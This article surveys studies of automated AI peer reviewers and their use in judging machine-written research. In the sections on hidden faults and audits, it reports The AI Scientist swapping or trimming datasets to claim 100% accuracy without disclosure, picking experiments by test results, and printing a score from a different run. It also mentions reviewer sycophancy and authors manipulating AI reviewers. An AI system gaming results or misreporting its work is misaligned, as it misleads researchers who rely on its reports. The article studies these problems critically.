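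The sample was also easier. Sahu and colleagues included every paper that ICLR had chosen for a talk or spotlight, but only 300 of its 3,115 posters. Talks and spotlights made up two thirds of the accepted papers in their sample, compared with 16% at the conference. Such papers should be easier to tell from rejected ones, so the 81.8% is not comparable with the accuracy figures for The AI Scientist's reviewer.

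Sahu and colleagues also tested a rebuttal stage, which The AI Scientist's reviewer lacks. After a simulated author replied to the reviews, the personas accepted more papers that ICLR had rejected, and the theorist persona's F1 score fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The researchers suspect sycophancy, a tendency to give way to whoever is speaking. Adding a rebuttal stage could make an automated reviewer less accurate.

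In a separate part of their study, a language model compared the text of reviews in pairs for qualities such as depth, clarity and helpfulness, and ranked average human reviews near the bottom. Yet the average human reviewer predicted ICLR's decisions better than any of the automated reviewers, so a reviewer who does better on one of these tasks does not necessarily do better on the other.

### Studies that judge the reviews themselves

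*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the strongest result for AI reviews. The study used 124 papers from a Harvard-run service that pays experts to review drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their expert review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed the same papers twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

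GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, compared the reviews without being told which were human, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate. To test whether the AI judge preferred AI prose, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

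King and Worthington's design measures whether a review is accurate, thorough and useful to an author, but not how well a reviewer selects papers, because the service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a draft suits a particular journal or meets a set standard. They also did not measure whether following the AI's advice improved authors' papers.

They cite two earlier comparisons at journals, which had opposite results. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told whether a human or an AI had written them. They scored the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The first comparison examined the substance of the comments and the second collected editors' ratings, so both could be sound despite their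 different results.

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a general AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. The system reviewed all the papers in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each. Its reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so there are no AI decisions to compare with the conference's.

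Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members, who gave 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also found that the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical mistakes. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

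The survey measures whether people found the reviews useful in practice, which tests on old decisions cannot do. But participation was voluntary, and everyone knew which review was the AI's. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because those reviews could not recommend rejecting their papers.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the AAAI system on planted errors, a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. They had a language model insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, against 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. They did not compare it with human reviewers, and because the test counted only flaws found, a reviewer could improve its score by listing more complaints.

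The system found 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those affecting a paper's significance. In the survey's written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. That weakness matters more to a conference choosing among technically sound papers than to an author looking for mistakes.

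## The reviewer as a judge of machine-written research

In their 2024 runs, Lu and colleagues generated 290 complete papers on three topics, far more than a small team could review carefully. Automated reviews cost at most $0.50 each, or $145 for all 290. At that price, developers can score every paper to rank ideas, pick out the best work and check whether a new version of their system improves on the last. However, the ICLR test used only papers by human authors, so it did not measure the reviewer's accuracy on machine-written ones.

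### Why accuracy on human papers may not carry over

People usually need some competence to produce polished prose and a full set of experiments, so a reviewer of human papers can do fairly well by rewarding these features. A language model can write a polished paper about an experiment that went wrong or never ran, so the same features may be much less informative about machine-written papers.

Even if the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, a smaller share of its acceptances would be right in a weaker batch of papers. In the ICLR test, where 37% of the sample was good enough for ICLR, about 53% of GPT-4o's acceptances were right with the threshold of 6. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 machine-written papers deserve acceptance. At the same error rates, the reviewer would accept about 31 of those 50 and 295 of the other 950, so only 9% of its acceptances would be right.

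The top-scoring paper's score will also tend to overstate its quality. If scores and quality both follow bell curves and correlate at *ρ*, the highest-scoring of 50 papers will score about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, but its expected quality will be only 2.25*ρ* above. The reviewer's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score at ICLR. If that correlation held for machine-written papers, human reviewers would be expected to rate the top paper only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. The correlation could fall further if a system revises its papers to raise their scores, since some revisions will do so without improving the research.

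### Scores that depend on the reviewer

Lu and colleagues had four language models write papers on diffusion models, small text generators and "grokking", a sudden improvement that some networks show late in training. Yamada and colleagues later published their o4-mini reviewer's scores for what appear to be the same papers, leaving out about 20 of them. The table gives the mean score from the 2024 reviewer, then the mean from the 2026 one.

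| Model that wrote the papers | Diffusion | Text generation | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.82 / 2.97 | 4.05 / 2.89 | 3.44 / 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 / 2.81 | 3.25 / 2.60 | 2.92 / 2.67 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 3.32 / 2.61 | 3.21 / 2.63 | 3.13 / 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.30 / 1.30 | 2.31 / 1.16 | 2.00 / 1.11 |

The order of the models is nearly the same under both reviewers, with Sonnet first and Llama last on every topic. Lu and colleagues also found Sonnet's papers the best when they read them. But the scores are 0.7 points lower on average under the newer reviewer. In 2024 the best diffusion paper scored 6, which supported the claim that the system could write papers above a top conference's acceptance threshold "as judged by our automated reviewer". Under the newer reviewer, no diffusion paper scores above 4, a borderline reject, although the paper that scored 6 could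 be one of those missing from the later set.

The lower scores also count in the newer reviewer's favour. It would accept about half of the human-written papers that ICLR rejected, yet it gives most of these machine-written papers low scores, so fluent writing alone is not enough to get a high score.

Lu and colleagues closely examined one paper, the diffusion paper whose review included a complaint about an "autoencoder aggregator". The paper proposed a network with two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for local detail. The automated reviewer scored it 5 and recommended rejection, citing too little theory, simple datasets and heavy computing requirements.

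Lu and colleagues found more specific faults. The local branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but the code used only two dimensions of it, so the enlargement had no real effect. The reviewer asked for more detail about this step but did not identify the error, and they concluded that the reviewer had "only partially captured" the paper's true shortcomings. The paper also described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement on a measure where lower is better. A reader could spot this mistake from the text, but the printed review does not mention it. Finally, the paper named the wrong model of graphics processor, which the reviewer could not have detected without knowing what hardware the system had run on.

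### What the quality trend rests on

In their 2026 article, Yamada and colleagues use the reviewer to measure progress. They report that models released later write better papers (p < 0.00001), and infer that future versions will be substantially better. They tested 11 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. Each data point averages six papers for the newer version of The AI Scientist, which writes its experimental code from scratch, or three for the older version.

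The six papers come from only three ideas, each written up twice, so a p-value that treats them as independent samples of a model's research would overstate the certainty. There is also no matching set of human scores for the trend. Newer models probably run better experiments because they program better, but they also write better, and the reviewer's scores don't separate the two.

A second result is that paper scores rose with computing power. Yamada and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 make between 4 and 32 attempts at its experiments in the later stages of a project. They generated six papers at each of four budgets and had the reviewer score each paper five times. They calculated the error bars as if the 30 scores at each budget were independent, but repeated reviews of one paper don't measure how much quality varies between papers. If the five reviews of each paper largely agree, the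 error bars should be up to √5, or about 2.2, times as wide.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), however, lists review scores for papers from six research systems, and the second version of The AI Scientist scores lower than the first. Ten papers from the first version average 3.30, while three from the second average 2.75. Three papers are too few to show that the system got worse, but the result is a reason to check the trend with more than one judge. The report concludes that review scores alone are insufficient for evaluation.

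### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lower standards. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The organisers agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated but not which ones.

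One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. Yamada and colleagues withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any AI-generated paper, as the field had not yet agreed on rules for publishing such work. The other two papers fell short, with scores of 3, 4 and 7 for one and 3, 3 and 3 for the other, according to slides from NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). One success in three is below the workshop's usual rate, but three typical submissions would have at most one success about 22% of the time.

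People had chosen the three papers by picking 3 ideas out of 161, then one experimental run and one write-up for each, from 30 runs and 37 write-ups in all. They rejected code that failed or did not test the idea, and drafts with broken citations or figures, but did not edit the papers they kept. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, at a higher total cost. Somebody would still have had to find them among the rest, which is what an automated reviewer is supposed to do. *XScientist* (2026), a paper on another research system, rightly warns that the result is "not an unbiased 1/3 autonomous success rate".

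The team's own researchers thought that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's. The automated reviewer also rated all three below the conference's standard. After Yamada and colleagues adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it rated one paper above the workshop's standard, the same one the human reviewers favoured. The team reports only its verdicts for this check, not its scores. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since picking one paper at random would have matched the human reviewers' choice a third of the time.

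The successful paper tested a penalty meant to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that the penalty did not work. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes the reported accuracies unreliable. The workshop reviewers mainly criticized the motivation for the penalty and the narrow range of experiments. The paper also suggested that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its internal memory), but the code applied it to the inputs. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 repeated this mistake in the summary.

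### Faults that the paper does not show

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, 2025) looked for such hidden faults in the second version of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source research system. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a secret rule, so the models could not have seen it in training. They set up situations in which a careless or biased researcher would go wrong.

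In one experiment, the systems had to choose 4 of 20 datasets to test a method on. The easiest group made up 47% of The AI Scientist's choices when the prompt listed the best previous result on each dataset, and 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list.

In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so legitimate accuracy could not be much higher than 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But in 3 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy after replacing the dataset with one of its own or using only part of the original. The finished papers did not always disclose the change.

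The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which results to report. Researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data and keep the test set for one final check, because picking the best of many test results inflates the reported performance. Luo and colleagues offered The AI Scientist five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on all the data. It never chose the worst one. When they reversed only the test results, so that the weakest candidate appeared to do best there, it chose that candidate 49% of the time.

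They then tested whether an AI auditor could detect these faults. For each of four types of fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half of them faulty. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judge each project with and without its code and experiment logs. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
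| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The natural output contained few or no cases of some faults, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code and logs, which may have left no trace in the paper for any reviewer to find. The experiment therefore shows how much the paper leaves out more than how carefully the model reads. Even with access to everything, the auditor raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects.

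Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers. Yamada and colleagues accept that logs could improve the reviews, but say they left them out to keep the comparison with human reviewers fair. That reason makes sense for the ICLR test, but it is weaker when the reviewer judges The AI Scientist's own papers, because the system stores the code and results of every experiment and could easily supply them.

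### Whether AI reviewers find errors in the text

Reviewers can miss even errors that are visible in the paper itself. In the conference experiment with one paper and three flawed variants, GPT-4 consistently found one of the three planted errors. It sometimes found another after hints and never found the third, according to the NeurIPS slides. It found about half of the errors in a separate set of short papers written to contain them.

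In a much larger test, *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 insert errors into papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. This produced 713 papers, each with an error that undermined a central claim. Five models were then asked to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its top ten guesses for 39.1% of papers and among its top three for 19.2%. With ten guesses, the other four models found the right passage in 19.8% to 35.2% of papers.

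These figures are lower than the 64% that Biswas and colleagues reported for the AAAI system, but the two tests used different errors and different ways of counting a success. The figures are also a year old, and newer models may do considerably better. The models in *FLAWS* were told to look for errors, which gave them an advantage over The AI Scientist's reviewer, which has to fill in a whole conference form and whose prompt does not single out error-finding. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models found fewer flaws when asked for a general review than when asked to find mistakes.

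Judging novelty requires information from outside the paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) instructs its research agents to check whether an idea already exists under another name, is a special case of something more general, or has already failed. The 2026 reviewer can't make these checks because it does not search the literature and relies on what o4-mini learnt in training.

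There is also the possibility of deliberate deception, since, as Luo and colleagues note, authors have already manipulated AI reviewers into giving favourable verdicts.

### Adding audits to scores

Some developers now check a paper against the work behind it. *ScientistOne* (2026) introduces an audit that compares a paper's claims with its code, results and bibliography, and applies it to 15 papers from each of five systems. For the second version of The AI Scientist, the auditors could verify the reported scores in only 5 of the 12 papers where they could run this check. In one audited paper, the chosen experiment had scored 22.79, but the text reported 25.39, which came from a different run. A reviewer reading only the paper would have no reason to doubt the reported score. The audit comes from the developers of a competing system, so an outside team should repeat it. Still, checking a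 reported number against a results file requires less judgment than scoring a paper.

*ScientistTwo* (2026) combines the two approaches. An AI reviewer's comments guide the system as it refines its ideas, which takes 2.5 days per paper on average. Other agents then compare the manuscript with the code and correct any discrepancies in the description of the method. The finished papers pass all four parts of the audit, but some fail without the correcting agents.

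Optimising for an audit is safer than optimising for a reviewer's score, because making a paper match its code is worthwhile in itself. But a paper that accurately describes a badly designed experiment could still pass the audit, so separate tests of scientific quality are necessary, and these remain rare. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most published evaluations are based on whether a system completed its task or what score a reviewer gave it.

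### Judging research proposals

Ranking ideas before anyone runs an experiment is harder, because the judge has no results to examine. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. Under a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Under a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.65. As with The AI Scientist's reviewer, the instructions largely determined how strict the judge was.
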